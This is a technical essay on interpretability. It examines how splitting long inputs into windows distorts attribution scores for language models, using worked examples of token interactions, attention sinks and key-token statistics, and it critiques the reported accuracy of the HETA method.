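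Nearly all sets of tokens cross a window boundary. Four windows of 512 tokens contain a quarter of the pairs in a 2,048-token input, a sixteenth of the triples and ever smaller shares of larger sets. Windowing can work only because most dividends are very small. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* reports that in trained neural networks, most dividends across all $2^n$ sets of input variables were close to zero and a few were large. Calculating them all requires the model's output on every subset, which is possible only with a small number of variables, so the result may not carry over to thousands of tokens. How often sets with large dividends cross a window boundary in real text is an empirical question.

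### A contract with its evidence in two windows

In an invented example, passage A comes near the start of a long supply contract and defines the delivery date as 1 June. Passage B, 1,500 tokens later, makes payment due 30 days after delivery. The question is when payment is due, and the correct answer is 1 July.

Suppose that the model gives this answer a probability of about 1.2% when it reads only the question. Adding A raises the log-probability by 0.1, adding B raises it by 0.5, and adding both raises it by 4.0. The probability is then about 66% with both passages and only 2% with B alone. The dividends are 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and

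$$w(AB) = 4.0 - 0.1 - 0.5 = 3.4$$

for the pair. Isolated windows credit the two passages with a total of 0.6 out of 4.0. The missing 85% is the pair's dividend, which belongs to neither window.

The Shapley value gives each passage the gain it produces alone plus half of the surplus, a two-player rule that the game theorist Hart notes. A therefore scores 1.8 and B scores 2.2. With full-context leave-one-out, removing A lowers the gain from 4.0 to 0.5, so A scores 3.5, and removing B lowers it from 4.0 to 0.1, so B scores 3.9.

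Scoring windows in isolation can also rank passages wrongly. Suppose that passage C sets a price review for 1 July. The review has nothing to do with payment, but mentioning the date raises the answer's log-probability by 0.2, whatever else is present. The isolated scores rank B first with 0.5, C second with 0.2 and A last with 0.1. If we kept only the top two passages to shorten the prompt, we would discard A, which gives the delivery date, and the probability of the correct answer would fall to about 2.4%, compared with 66% if we kept A and B.

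A passage can also lose all of its credit. Dehez calls one player necessary for another if the second contributes nothing without the first, and cites a lemma that every set containing the second but not the first then has a dividend of zero. So if B had no effect without A, B would get exactly zero credit in any window that contained B but not A.

### The same fact in two places

Now change the contract so that A and B both give 1 July as the payment date. Either passage raises the log-probability by 4.0, and so do both together. The pair's dividend is negative:

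$$w(AB) = 4.0 - 4.0 - 4.0 = -4.0$$

| Score | Joint evidence: A | B | Total | Redundant evidence: A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated windows | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Full-context leave-one-out | 3.5 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Isolated windows miss evidence that works only in combination and count repeated evidence more than once. Full-context leave-one-out detects evidence that works only in combination but misses passages that can replace each other. Block masking gives the same scores as leave-one-out here if A and B are in different blocks.

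Each row is useful for some purpose. Scores of 4.0 and 4.0 are more helpful than two zeros for finding every place where the contract states the payment date, while the zeros correctly show that deleting one clause would not change the answer. The Shapley value gives a sensible total in both cases, but 2.0 and 2.0 do not show whether the passages support or repeat each other.

Isolated windows can therefore give too much total credit or too little. Economists often assume that a group achieves at least as much together as its parts do separately, and Dehez does so throughout, on the grounds that cooperation is beneficial or at least harmless. Under that assumption, isolated windows could never give too much total credit, but repeated text violates it. Positive and negative dividends can also cancel. If a contract had one straddling pair worth 3.4 and another worth −3.4, the window totals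 would add up to the full effect even though all four passages had the wrong scores.

Measuring every pair does not always correct the total. With three copies of the payment date in three windows, the isolated gains add up to 12.0. Each of the three pairs has a dividend of −4.0, so adding them brings the total to 0. Adding the dividend of all three copies together, +4.0, gives the correct total of 4.0. *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* (2024) handles such cases with an OR interaction, which it describes as a special form of the Harsanyi dividend. An OR interaction can represent the three copies with one term instead of the seven that ordinary dividends need.

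### Overlapping windows

When windows overlap, the sum of their gains counts some dividends more than once. If $c(T)$ is the number of windows that contain the whole of $T$, the difference becomes

$$g(N) - \sum_k g(W_k) = \sum_T \big(1 - c(T)\big)\, w(T)$$

Adding up the gains of the windows counts each set of tokens once for every window that contains it, so a set in two windows is counted twice and a set that fits in no window is missed. Subtracting the gain of each overlap between neighbouring windows fixes the double counting. The $c$ windows that contain a set are consecutive, so the set is also in $c - 1$ of the overlaps and ends up counted once. This correction does not recover the sets that fit in no window.

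Suppose A and B are short passages 300 tokens apart in the middle of the contract, the windows are 512 tokens long and the stride is 256. If one window contains both passages, one of its neighbours contains only A and the other only B. The gain is 4.0 for the window with both, 0.1 for the window with A and 0.5 for the window with B, which add up to 4.6. One overlap between these windows contains only A and the other only B, so subtracting their gains of 0.1 and 0.5 leaves the correct total of 4.0.

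In practice people usually average the scores across windows, which causes a different loss. Passage A has a Shapley value of 1.8 in the window it shares with B and 0.1 in the other window, so its average is 0.95. B's average is 1.35. Their averages sum to 2.3 out of 4.0, although one of the windows contains all the evidence.

How much of an interaction survives averaging depends on the distance $\delta$ between the two tokens. In the middle of a long text, each token is in $W/s$ windows if the stride divides the window length evenly. Two tokens share $(W-\delta)/s$ windows on average over their possible positions. The averaged Shapley values therefore include the fraction

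$$\frac{(W-\delta)/s}{W/s} = 1 - \frac{\delta}{W}$$

of the pair's dividend. At a distance of 128 tokens in a 512-token window, a quarter of the interaction is lost on average. At 256 tokens, half is lost, even though such pairs always share a window. The stride cancels out, so a smaller one makes the result less dependent on where the boundaries fall but does not restore any of the average loss. The same formula works for larger sets if $\delta$ is the distance from the first token to the last.

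### A shorter input changes the model's calculation

The calculations so far assume that the model's output on an isolated window equals $v(W_k)$, its output when all the other tokens are masked. This is true if masking means deleting the text. If it means replacing tokens with a placeholder and keeping their positions, an isolated window produces a somewhat different gain, $g(W_k) + \varepsilon_k$. The difference between the full effect and the windowed total is then

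$$\sum_{T \text{ in no single window}} w(T) \;-\; \sum_k \varepsilon_k$$

for disjoint windows. The extra term can be large even when no two pieces of evidence interact, because cutting the text changes how the model processes what is left.

Splitting a text into windows leaves tokens near the start of each window with little text before them. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) examine this problem in *Train Short, Test Long* under the name "early token curse", which comes from an earlier paper of theirs. When a text is split into separate 1,000-token pieces, 10% of the model's predictions have 100 or fewer tokens of context. With 2,000-token pieces, the share is 5%.

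Press and colleagues measured how splitting Wikipedia articles into separate pieces affects perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token. A model with ordinary position embeddings, trained on 512-token sequences, had a perplexity of 20.05 on separate pieces. Perplexity fell to 18.35 when a window advanced one token at a time, giving almost every prediction the maximum context. That is an average gain of about 0.09 in log-probability per token.

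A model trained on 3,072-token sequences had a perplexity of 18.67 on separate pieces, 1.38 lower than the 512-token model. With the one-token stride the gap shrank to 0.32, so about three quarters of the apparent advantage of long context came from having fewer tokens near the start of a piece. The one-token stride is too slow for most purposes. Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023) found in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* that it was more than 44 times slower than evaluating separate pieces, averaged over window sizes from 16 to about 512 tokens.

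In windowed attribution, the effect depends on where the target is. If the question and answer come at the end of each window, the answer has a full window before it, so the perplexity figures do not apply to it directly. But the model still has to interpret the first tokens of each window without the text before them. About a fifth of the tokens in a 512-token window have at most 100 tokens before them. If a window opens with "thereof is payable 30 days later", the model may not be able to tell what is payable. If the target is a token inside the window, choosing one from the second half gives it at least 256 tokens of context.

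Qin and colleagues also derive exactly how a window changes the output of one attention head. An attention head collects a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, and the weights always sum to 1. Let $p$ be the share of the weight that goes to text outside the window when the model reads everything, and let $\bar u_{\text{out}}$ and $\bar u_{\text{in}}$ be the weighted averages of the vectors outside and inside. The change is

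$$o_{\text{full}} - o_{\text{window}} = p\,(\bar u_{\text{out}} - \bar u_{\text{in}})$$

The printed version has the sign reversed, but this does not matter because the paper uses only the size of the difference. The formula combines the loss of the outside text's contribution with the redistribution of its weight to the tokens inside the window. If $p = 0.3$, each remaining weight rises by 43%. Attention-based scores in the window rise too, although the tokens have not become more important. The formula is exact for one layer with the same inputs, but in higher layers the vectors have already changed.

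### Attention sinks

Language models pay disproportionate attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens have no relevant meaning. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron et al., 2026) describes these tokens, known as attention sinks, as a place for the model to put attention it has no use for. Citing earlier work, the paper reports that performance collapses when a sliding attention window moves past the sinks. Keeping the first four tokens visible at all times prevents the collapse.

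Isolated windows differ slightly because each has its own first tokens, which presumably become the new sinks. The model may still work well, but the attention pattern depends on where the window begins. With a stride of 256, the token at position 256 is in the middle of the first window and at the start of the second. Its attention rollout score could be very low in the first and very high in the second, so the average would be a poor measure of its contribution to the answer. If the model normally reads a special token at the start of a text, it makes sense to add that token to every window and exclude it from the scores.

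### Chains outside the window

Information can reach the answer through text that contains no evidence. For example, the model might read the delivery date in passage A and store it at a later heading, "Payment terms", where the final position retrieves it. If the window contains A and the question but not the heading, the model cannot use this route. In terms of dividends, the loss is an interaction between A and the heading. Replacing the heading with a placeholder might preserve the route, because the model can still store information at that position, but deleting the heading removes the position too.

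Such chains can cover long distances. In a model with sliding-window attention, each position attends only to the most recent $w$ tokens, but information can move one window further in each layer. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, information can come from about $lw$ tokens away after $l$ layers. With 512-token attention windows, five layers are enough to connect the first and last tokens of a 2,048-token input. In isolated windows, no number of layers can connect text in one window with text in another.

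Chains do not always make up for the lost attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues restricted existing models to sliding windows without retraining them and kept the first four tokens visible. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 75.6% with full attention, 41.7% with a 512-token window, 25.4% with 256 tokens and 0% with 64. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 50.8% to 49.2% with a 512-token window. On six benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, models with 64-token windows kept 99% of their average full-attention score.

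The GSM8K prompts include five worked examples, and the model then writes out its solution, so a small window may no longer include the question by the time the model is halfway through. The results show that an attention window can leave one task almost unaffected and make another impossible, but not how much of the fall came from broken chains and how much from losing direct access to the text.

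Pramanik and colleagues criticise attention-based attribution for missing indirect, multi-step influence. If HETA's long-input experiments did use isolated chunks, the windows would remove many of the paths that carry this influence.

### Equal weight for every window

The last loss comes from merging the scores and can occur even if the model reads the whole input every time. When Pramanik and colleagues rescale HETA's gate within each window, an irrelevant window gets as much total weight as the one with the evidence.

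Suppose there are four disjoint windows, again with invented numbers. Before the rescaling, the window with the evidence holds 70% of the gate and the other three hold 10% each. Afterwards, each window holds 25% of the total. With the 390 windows of a 100,000-token input, the window with the evidence would hold about 0.26% after the rescaling.

To see the effect on individual scores, suppose one window contains the password "Yin" and half of the gate, and another contains an irrelevant word and half of the gate. In the earlier example, the average of the curvature and the KL divergence was 1.08 for "Yin". If the irrelevant word has the same curvature but a KL divergence of only 0.01, its average is 0.205.

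In another case in the table, the password is in the first window, where attention sinks take 90% of the gate and "Yin" gets half of the remaining 10%.

| Gate sums to 1 over | Sinks in the password's window | Score for "Yin" | Score for irrelevant word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | No | 0.35 × 1.08 = 0.378 | 0.05 × 0.205 = 0.010 | 37 |
| Each window | No | 0.50 × 1.08 = 0.540 | 0.50 × 0.205 = 0.103 | 5.3 |
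| Whole input | Yes | 0.035 × 1.08 = 0.038 | 0.05 × 0.205 = 0.010 | 3.7 |
| Each window | Yes | 0.05 × 1.08 = 0.054 | 0.50 × 0.205 = 0.103 | 0.53 |

Rescaling reduces the advantage of "Yin" by a factor of seven, the ratio between the two windows' original shares. "Yin" still ranks above the irrelevant word without sinks, but with sinks the irrelevant word scores almost twice as high as the password. HETA's gate also depends on the size of the vector each token passes on, so the effect would be weaker if sink tokens pass on small vectors.

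The problem is worse for methods that normalise the final scores in each window, because no KL term is left to give the evidence more weight. A 10,000-token Hagazin prompt would need 39 overlapping windows, and the password would typically be in two of them. Even if the password received all the credit in both, about 95% of the total would go to irrelevant text. The merging rule alone would be enough to produce proportions similar to those Zhang and colleagues found with full-length attribution, where the model and the method were responsible.

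With full-context windows, the remedy is simply to merge the unnormalised scores and normalise once at the end. This also works for leave-one-out scores and Shapley values from isolated windows, as long as every window has the same question and answer. These scores measure changes in log-probability, so an irrelevant window's total can be close to zero. The remedy does not work for attention rollout in isolated windows, because the attention weights at each position already sum to 1. Any weight that does not go to the question must go to the window's tokens, even if none of them is relevant.

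## How often do predictions depend on text outside a window?

Researchers cannot compute the dividend of every set of tokens in a long text, but they can hide everything before a certain point and measure how much the model's predictions change. The change is tiny for most tokens in ordinary documents. In one collection of 10,000 government reports, 1.42% of tokens became much harder to predict when the model could read only about the previous 4,096 tokens. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how often windowed attribution is wrong, because it counts every kind of dependence on distant text, and windowed attribution misses only some kinds.

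### Context length probing

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) introduced an early method in which a model predicts each token from the previous token alone, then from the previous two, and so on up to 1,023. Let $P_c$ be the model's next-token distribution when it reads the last $c$ tokens. The KL divergence $D_c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{1023}\,\|\,P_c)$ measures how much the prediction changes when the model reads only the last $c$ tokens instead of all 1,023.

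A token's differential importance score is the fall in this divergence when the token joins the context. For the token $d$ places before the target, it is

$$\Delta_d = D_{d-1} - D_d$$

One example is a scene from a Harry Potter story in which an owl swoops through a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds". When the target is "birds", some of the largest drops come from "owl" and "swoop".

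A single run over 1,023 tokens gives a prediction at every position, so it covers every context length once. For a text of N tokens, moving the window along one token at a time covers all positions and context lengths in about N runs, instead of about 1,000N.

Cífka and Liutkus tested GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2 on eight documents, totaling 20,672 tokens, from fiction, an online manual and the European Parliament. Most of the improvement in prediction came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but GPT-J kept getting better at them as the context grew, and beyond 162 tokens it predicted them better than common nouns. The average size of the scores fell with distance, roughly as a power law. The longest context was 1,023 tokens, so Cífka and Liutkus could not detect any dependence beyond that.

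The scores also depend on the order in which tokens are added to the context, which runs from nearest to farthest. Cífka and Liutkus warn that a token with a high score may matter only in combination with the text that follows it. Their online demo can also use log-probability instead of KL divergence, in which case a token gets the full dividend of every set in which it is the earliest member. In the contract example, passage B would score 0.5 and the earlier passage A would score 3.5. If both passages gave the same payment date, B would score 4.0 and A would score 0. The scores add up to the correct total in both cases, but the farther passage gets the whole interaction.

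### Key tokens

An average over all tokens can hide a model's failure to use distant text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with LongEval, a test in which the model must return the number from one line of a long list in the prompt. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of CLEX-7B, a model adapted for long inputs, fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, but its perplexity on the rest of the answer, which mostly repeats the question's wording, rose only from 2.22 to 2.24. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* had also suggested that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local text.

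Fang and colleagues therefore look for the tokens that need distant text. A strong reference model predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from about the last 4,096 tokens. A token $x_i$ is a key token if it passes two tests:

$$\log P(x_i \mid \text{full}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{short}) > 2$$

$$\log P(x_i \mid \text{full}) > -2$$

The first test requires the token to be at least 7.4 times as likely with the full context as with the short one. The second test requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full context. This excludes, for example, a token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, because the model still fails to predict it. On LongEval, the first measure alone distinguished the answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy, and the two measures together reached 98.2%.

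LongPPL is a model's perplexity on these key tokens only. Across a range of long-context models, its correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, was −0.96, compared with −0.18 for ordinary perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, so a good measure should have a strong negative correlation with the scores. Repeated phrases do not explain the result, since perplexity on phrases that had already appeared in the text had a correlation of only −0.44.

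Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens in GovReport, a dataset of long government reports, passed the first test. They give 64 tokens as an example of a short context when they introduce the measure, but they use 4,096 for LongPPL itself, and fewer tokens need text from outside a longer local context. Three studies from 2026, all using GovReport, give figures for both tests together. The largest count comes from *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues). *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, also by Qiao, Xu and colleagues, uses LongPPL to compare models that mix full attention with kinds that need less computation. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* repeats the measurement with a different reference model.

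| Study | Reference model | Documents | Longest input, in tokens | Key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* | Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 32,768 | 1.42% |
| *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* | Llama-3.1-8B | 8,898 | about 16,000 | about 0.6% |
| *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* | Qwen3-8B | 50 | 32,768 | at least 0.24% |

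The last figure is a minimum because it is calculated as if every document were the maximum length. Part of the difference between the first two comes from input length. The first 4,096 tokens of a document have no distant text to depend on, and they make up 31% of the average input in the study of hybrid models but only 13% in the larger count. Excluding those tokens, the shares are about 0.8% and 1.6%.

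The number of key tokens also varies widely between documents. In the larger count, half of the documents had 330 or fewer, but the range was from 6 to 7,127, more than a fifth of a 32,768-token input. Distant text can make predictions worse. About 25% of all tokens were easy to predict from the full context but slightly easier from the local context alone.

With a lower threshold, many more tokens appear to depend on distant text. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted any improvement when they doubled the context of three models on six books. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens made 53–55% of tokens more likely and 44–45% less likely. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 still made 40–45% more likely and 35–42% less likely. Most of these changes must have been tiny or cancelled out, since the average log-probability per token for one of the models,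 Yi-6B, rose by only 0.09 between 2,000 and 64,000.

Nouns, adjectives and the first tokens of words gained most from longer inputs. Tokens also gained more when the added text often contained the same five-token phrase. But the models became more confident with longer inputs even when they were wrong, so a small rise in probability may be unrelated to the content of the distant text. LongPPL's stricter threshold seems more useful for attribution, which tests whether a passage noticeably changed the answer.

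### One distant passage or two

LongPPL removes all distant text at once. If we ignore the side effects of shortening the input, the difference in its first test is the sum of the dividends of every set that contains at least one distant token. This sum includes the effects of distant tokens acting alone, with nearby tokens, and with each other.

Suppose all the evidence about a payment date is more than 4,096 tokens before the answer. The attribution method uses disjoint isolated windows with the question copied into each, and passages A and B are in different windows. With the same invented numbers as before:

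| Distant evidence | Full minus short log-probability | Total credit from isolated windows |
|---|---|---|
| One passage that gives the date | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A and B, which work only together | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| A and B, which each give the date | 4.0 | 8.0 |

LongPPL's first test treats these three cases the same, but attribution within isolated windows is correct only in the first case, because there one window contains both the fact and the question.

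LongPPL can also miss an interaction altogether. If A and B are 1,500 tokens apart and both within the last 4,096 tokens, hiding the earlier text changes nothing, but isolated 512-token windows lose 85% of the effect.

The full-minus-short difference directly measures the loss in one design, the single truncated window that Pramanik and colleagues assume in their error analysis. But a 512-token window would leave out more text than LongPPL's local context of about 4,096 tokens does, so 1.42% is probably too low an estimate of the share of predictions it would affect.

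Context length probing comes closer to measuring an interaction between two passages, A and B, but it provides only three of the four measurements needed. Shortening the text from the front measures the model's prediction of the target with both passages, with B alone and with neither. It can't measure the prediction with A alone, because every context that reaches back to A also includes B. Doubling the context, as Hu and colleagues do, has the same limitation and also combines the effects of thousands of added tokens. None of these studies isolated an interaction between two distant tokens, so their percentages don't measure how often isolated windows would lose one.

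### Attention heads that reach far back

Only some attention heads use distant text. In 2024 Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads, which copy facts from far back in the text to the position where the model uses them. They argued that these heads explain how models recall facts from long inputs. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks retrieval heads during training. Its findings suggest that test scores can level off while measures based on the heads keep changing.

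In their study of hybrid architectures, Qiao and colleagues tested which layers use information from distant text in small models with about 0.2 billion parameters. Half of the layers in each hybrid use full attention. The other half need less compute because they either attend only to a sliding window or compress the past into a fixed amount of memory. Stacked sliding-window layers can in principle relay information further than one window, but LongPPL barely changed when the lower-compute layers were limited to about 2,048 tokens at inference. Limiting the full-attention layers in the same way made LongPPL much worse in every hybrid.

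A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Qiao and colleagues hid one of eight possible numbers in a 16,000-token text, then trained a simple classifier after each layer to identify the number from the model's internal state at the last position. In the hybrids, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the model. The text contained a single planted fact, so this experiment also tests dependence on one distant passage.

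Hybrid models, which combine sliding-window and full-attention layers, developed retrieval heads more slowly with 2,048-token windows than with windows of 128 or 512 tokens. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". They explain that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to teach the full-attention layers to search further back. If they are right, this is indirect evidence that predicting ordinary text seldom requires distant context.

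They support the explanation by using gradients to measure how sensitive Llama-3.1-8B's output is to tokens at different distances. The gradients fell to a flat level beyond 2,048 tokens but were still substantial between 512 and 2,048, which is outside a 512-token window. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the formula in their appendix, they differentiate the sum of all the logits in the vocabulary, the scores that the model converts to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes that sum without changing any probability. The sum can also stay the same when the most likely word changes.

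Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* that some attention heads always attend to local text, while others switch between local and distant text depending on the query, the vector that a position uses to look up earlier positions. They report that nearby tokens alone are enough to predict which heads will need distant text. Their method approximates the distant attention scores statistically instead of computing each one.

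For example, suppose the scores of $n$ distant tokens follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Before normalisation, their total weight is about

$$n\,e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

If the attention scores of 1,536 distant tokens have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the tokens' total weight is about 2,500. If the nearby tokens have a total weight of 5,000, a third of the head's attention goes to distant text. For a query that gives a variance of 4, the distant weight is about 11,300, and its share rises to more than two thirds.

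A window that is long enough for one token of an answer may therefore be too short for the next. In "payment is due on 1 July", the model can probably produce the first four words from the question, but to produce the date it needs the contract. The date is harder to trace than a hidden password because the model has to work it out from two passages. The attention heads that copy a planted number may not be the ones that combine the two passages.

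### The predictions people ask about

Many tasks depend on distant text by design. Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from different passages. In variable tracking, a prompt might set X to 7, set Y equal to X thousands of tokens later, and then end with a question about the value of Y. The model needs both assignments to answer. In code, a function call may be far from the function's definition. An agent may run the wrong command because of a file it read hundreds of steps earlier, combined with an instruction from the user.

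Performance on ordinary text is a poor guide to performance on such tasks. Qiao and colleagues compared three small models on 19 short-context benchmarks and found average scores between 37.9 and 38.1. When the same models had to find facts in 16,000-token inputs, they scored 36.0, 49.6 and 67.8. A model with full attention in every layer scored lowest. The best model alternated full attention with 128-token windows and had no position encodings in its full-attention layers.

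Training experiments show a similar contrast. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on books, giving more weight to the tokens that gained most from distant text. Its LongEval accuracy was 46%, compared with 24% without the extra weight. Its average on six short-context tests was 36.9 with either kind of training. Its code completion score also stayed at 61.9, perhaps because the next line of a program often depends on the lines just above it. A call to a distant function, which someone might want to debug, is less typical.

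In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suspect that models struggle with long contexts partly because training gives every token equal weight. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026), who introduced EntropyLong, a method for building long training texts, blame the scarcity of genuine long-range dependencies in the training data. If such dependencies are scarce, a random sample of ordinary text is a particularly bad place to look for predictions that depend on text outside the window.

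People who request attributions may well ask where a date came from or why an agent deleted a file, but they rarely need to know why "of" follows "because". If they were 50 times as likely to ask about a key token as about any other, key tokens would make up about 42% of requests, despite being only 1.42% of the text.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain a key token. If key tokens were scattered at random through ordinary text, about 35% of 30-token passages would contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster in names, dates and figures, so fewer passages would contain any, but those that did would often contain several.

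## How much accuracy did windowed attribution lose in published tests?

When Pramanik and colleagues split HETA's computation into windows, its average AOPC fell by 0.04 to 0.06, from about 0.60, and its runtime fell by 34 to 46%. The test inputs probably included few cases where windowing would fail, which may be why the loss looks small. Some of the reported numbers also cannot be right as printed.

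### The main comparison

The most detailed test used GPT-J on inputs of 2,048 tokens, with 512-token windows that overlapped by half. The results are averaged over three datasets: LongRA, which contains separated word pairs such as "Japan" and "Tokyo"; TellMeWhy, which contains questions about why characters in short stories act as they do; and WikiBio, in which the model continues a biography from a short prompt.

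| Version of HETA | AOPC | DSA | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Relative memory | Leakage proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 4.68 | 1,280 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Rank-64 Hessian | 0.58 | 4.55 | 850 | 0.78 | 0.006 |
| Curvature in the last six layers only | 0.55 | 4.30 | 760 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| Windows | 0.56 | 4.40 | 690 | 0.72 | 0.021 |
| Windows and rank-64 Hessian | 0.59 | 4.58 | 610 | 0.66 | 0.010 |

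DSA measures how much of the score lands on the right part of the text (higher is better), and the leakage proxy measures disagreement near window boundaries (lower is better).

A second table in the same paper gives different values for the same input length and window size. Full HETA has an AOPC of 0.58 and takes 1,230 seconds. Windows lower the AOPC to 0.54 and the time to 690 seconds, and adding the rank-64 Hessian gives 0.55 and 580 seconds. Windows alone lower AOPC by 0.04 in both tables, but the combined version loses 0.01 in the first table and 0.03 in the second. The paper does not explain the difference.

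The second table gives averages of three runs with a standard deviation below 0.04, and the drop is also 0.04. If the deviation were 0.04, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.033, so the drop could easily be chance. Some loss is still likely, because the true deviation may be much smaller and windows lowered the AOPC of full HETA in every table and for every model.

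A drop of 0.04 would also cancel much of HETA's advantage over other methods. On LongRA, full HETA scored 0.60. ReAgent, which treats the model as a black box, scored 0.57, and ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing parts of the text, scored 0.54. Windowed HETA's averages of 0.54 and 0.56 are in the same range, although they come from a different mix of data.

### Windows cost less when the Hessian is less accurate

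Pramanik and colleagues also tested Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Their results make it possible to compare the effect of windows with and without the rank-64 approximation:

| Model | Input length | Full HETA: AOPC without and with windows | Change | Rank-64 HETA: AOPC without and with windows | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 2,048 | 0.60, 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.58, 0.59 | +0.01 |
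| GPT-J, 6 billion | 1,024 | 0.61, 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.59, 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | 1,024 | 0.60, 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.58, 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1,024 | 0.59, 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.58, 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 2,048 | 0.60, 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.58, 0.57 | −0.01 |

For Llama-3.1, all versions compute curvature in only the last six layers. Using windows cut the runtime from 1,180 to 720 seconds per 500 examples, and adding the low-rank Hessian reduced it further to 620 seconds.

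The low-rank approximation lowers AOPC by 0.01 or 0.02 without windows but raises it by 0.01 to 0.03 with them. It might help by filtering out noise that windows add to the curvature estimate, since a less accurate Hessian inside each window cannot restore interactions between tokens in different windows. If so, much of the loss from windowing came from noise.

HETA's printed curvature formula already discards interactions between tokens, so windowing cannot remove them from that term. The loss must have another cause, such as noisier estimates, missing context or the rescaling of the gate within each window. The comparison would be a better test of lost interactions if the full method measured them.

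GPT-J lost 0.06 at 1,024 tokens and 0.04 at 2,048, which is weak evidence against missing token pairs as the cause of the loss. By the coverage rule, three 512-token windows contain about 62% of the pairs in a 1,024-token input, while seven contain 34% of the pairs in a 2,048-token input, so a loss caused by missing pairs should grow with length. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two losses is small enough to be noise.

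HETA's default version, which combines windows with the low-rank Hessian, did nearly as well as full HETA in several other tests. Its F1 score for finding the tokens that support an answer, averaged over the four models, was 0.78, compared with 0.81 for full HETA. In a fact-checking test, showing the model only the 40% of tokens with the highest scores raised its accuracy by 3.3 points when the default version scored the tokens and by 3.7 points when full HETA did. But the fact-checking contexts were short, and an input of up to 512 tokens fits in a single window, so on such inputs the two versions differ only in their Hessians.

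### What the accuracy measures can miss

AOPC can barely change when an attribution method misses a piece of evidence. In the invented contract, full-length Shapley values rank the passages B, A, C. Isolated windows rank the irrelevant C above A, even though A gives the delivery date. Both rankings put B first, and deleting B already ruins the answer, so whether A or C is deleted next hardly affects AOPC.

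An insertion test works in the opposite direction. It starts with only the question, adds the highest-ranked passages first and records how far the target rises. With the contract's numbers, the two tests give:

| Ranking | Drop after each deletion | Deletion AOPC | Rise after each insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 3.9, 4.0, 4.2 | 3.03 | 0.5, 4.0, 4.2 | 2.18 |
| B, C, A | 3.9, 4.1, 4.2 | 3.05 | 0.5, 0.7, 4.2 | 1.35 |

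The wrong ranking scores slightly better than the correct one on the deletion test but 38% lower on the insertion test. Pramanik and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.51 for full HETA on LongRA but none for the windowed versions.

Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA) uses 2,000 paragraphs that Pramanik and colleagues built for it. Each contains part of a story summary from NarrativeQA, then a passage from the science question set SciQ, then the question about that passage. In one example, a character returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence explains that photosynthesis mainly occurs in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the tokens needed for the answer, and only tokens that both marked count as evidence.

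After scaling each method's scores to sum to 1 over the paragraph, the metric subtracts the story's share from the evidence's share:

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in \text{evidence}} a_i - \sum_{j \in \text{story}} a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the scaled score of token $i$. If the evidence gets 70% of the score, the story 10% and other words in the science passage 20%, the DSA is 0.6. The DSA cannot exceed 1, but the table for GPT-J has values above 4, and full HETA reaches 5.10 on Llama-3.1. Dividing these values by 10 would bring them into range, but no such factor appears in the paper.

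According to the caption of the main comparison, DSA was averaged over LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio. It is also unclear how this was done, because none of these datasets has the two-part paragraphs that the metric needs.

Even with a correct scale, DSA would be a weak test of windowing. The evidence is always in one passage, right before the question, and the irrelevant story is always farther away. A single window at the end of the text could do well, and so could a method that gave later tokens higher scores.

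### What the leakage proxy measures

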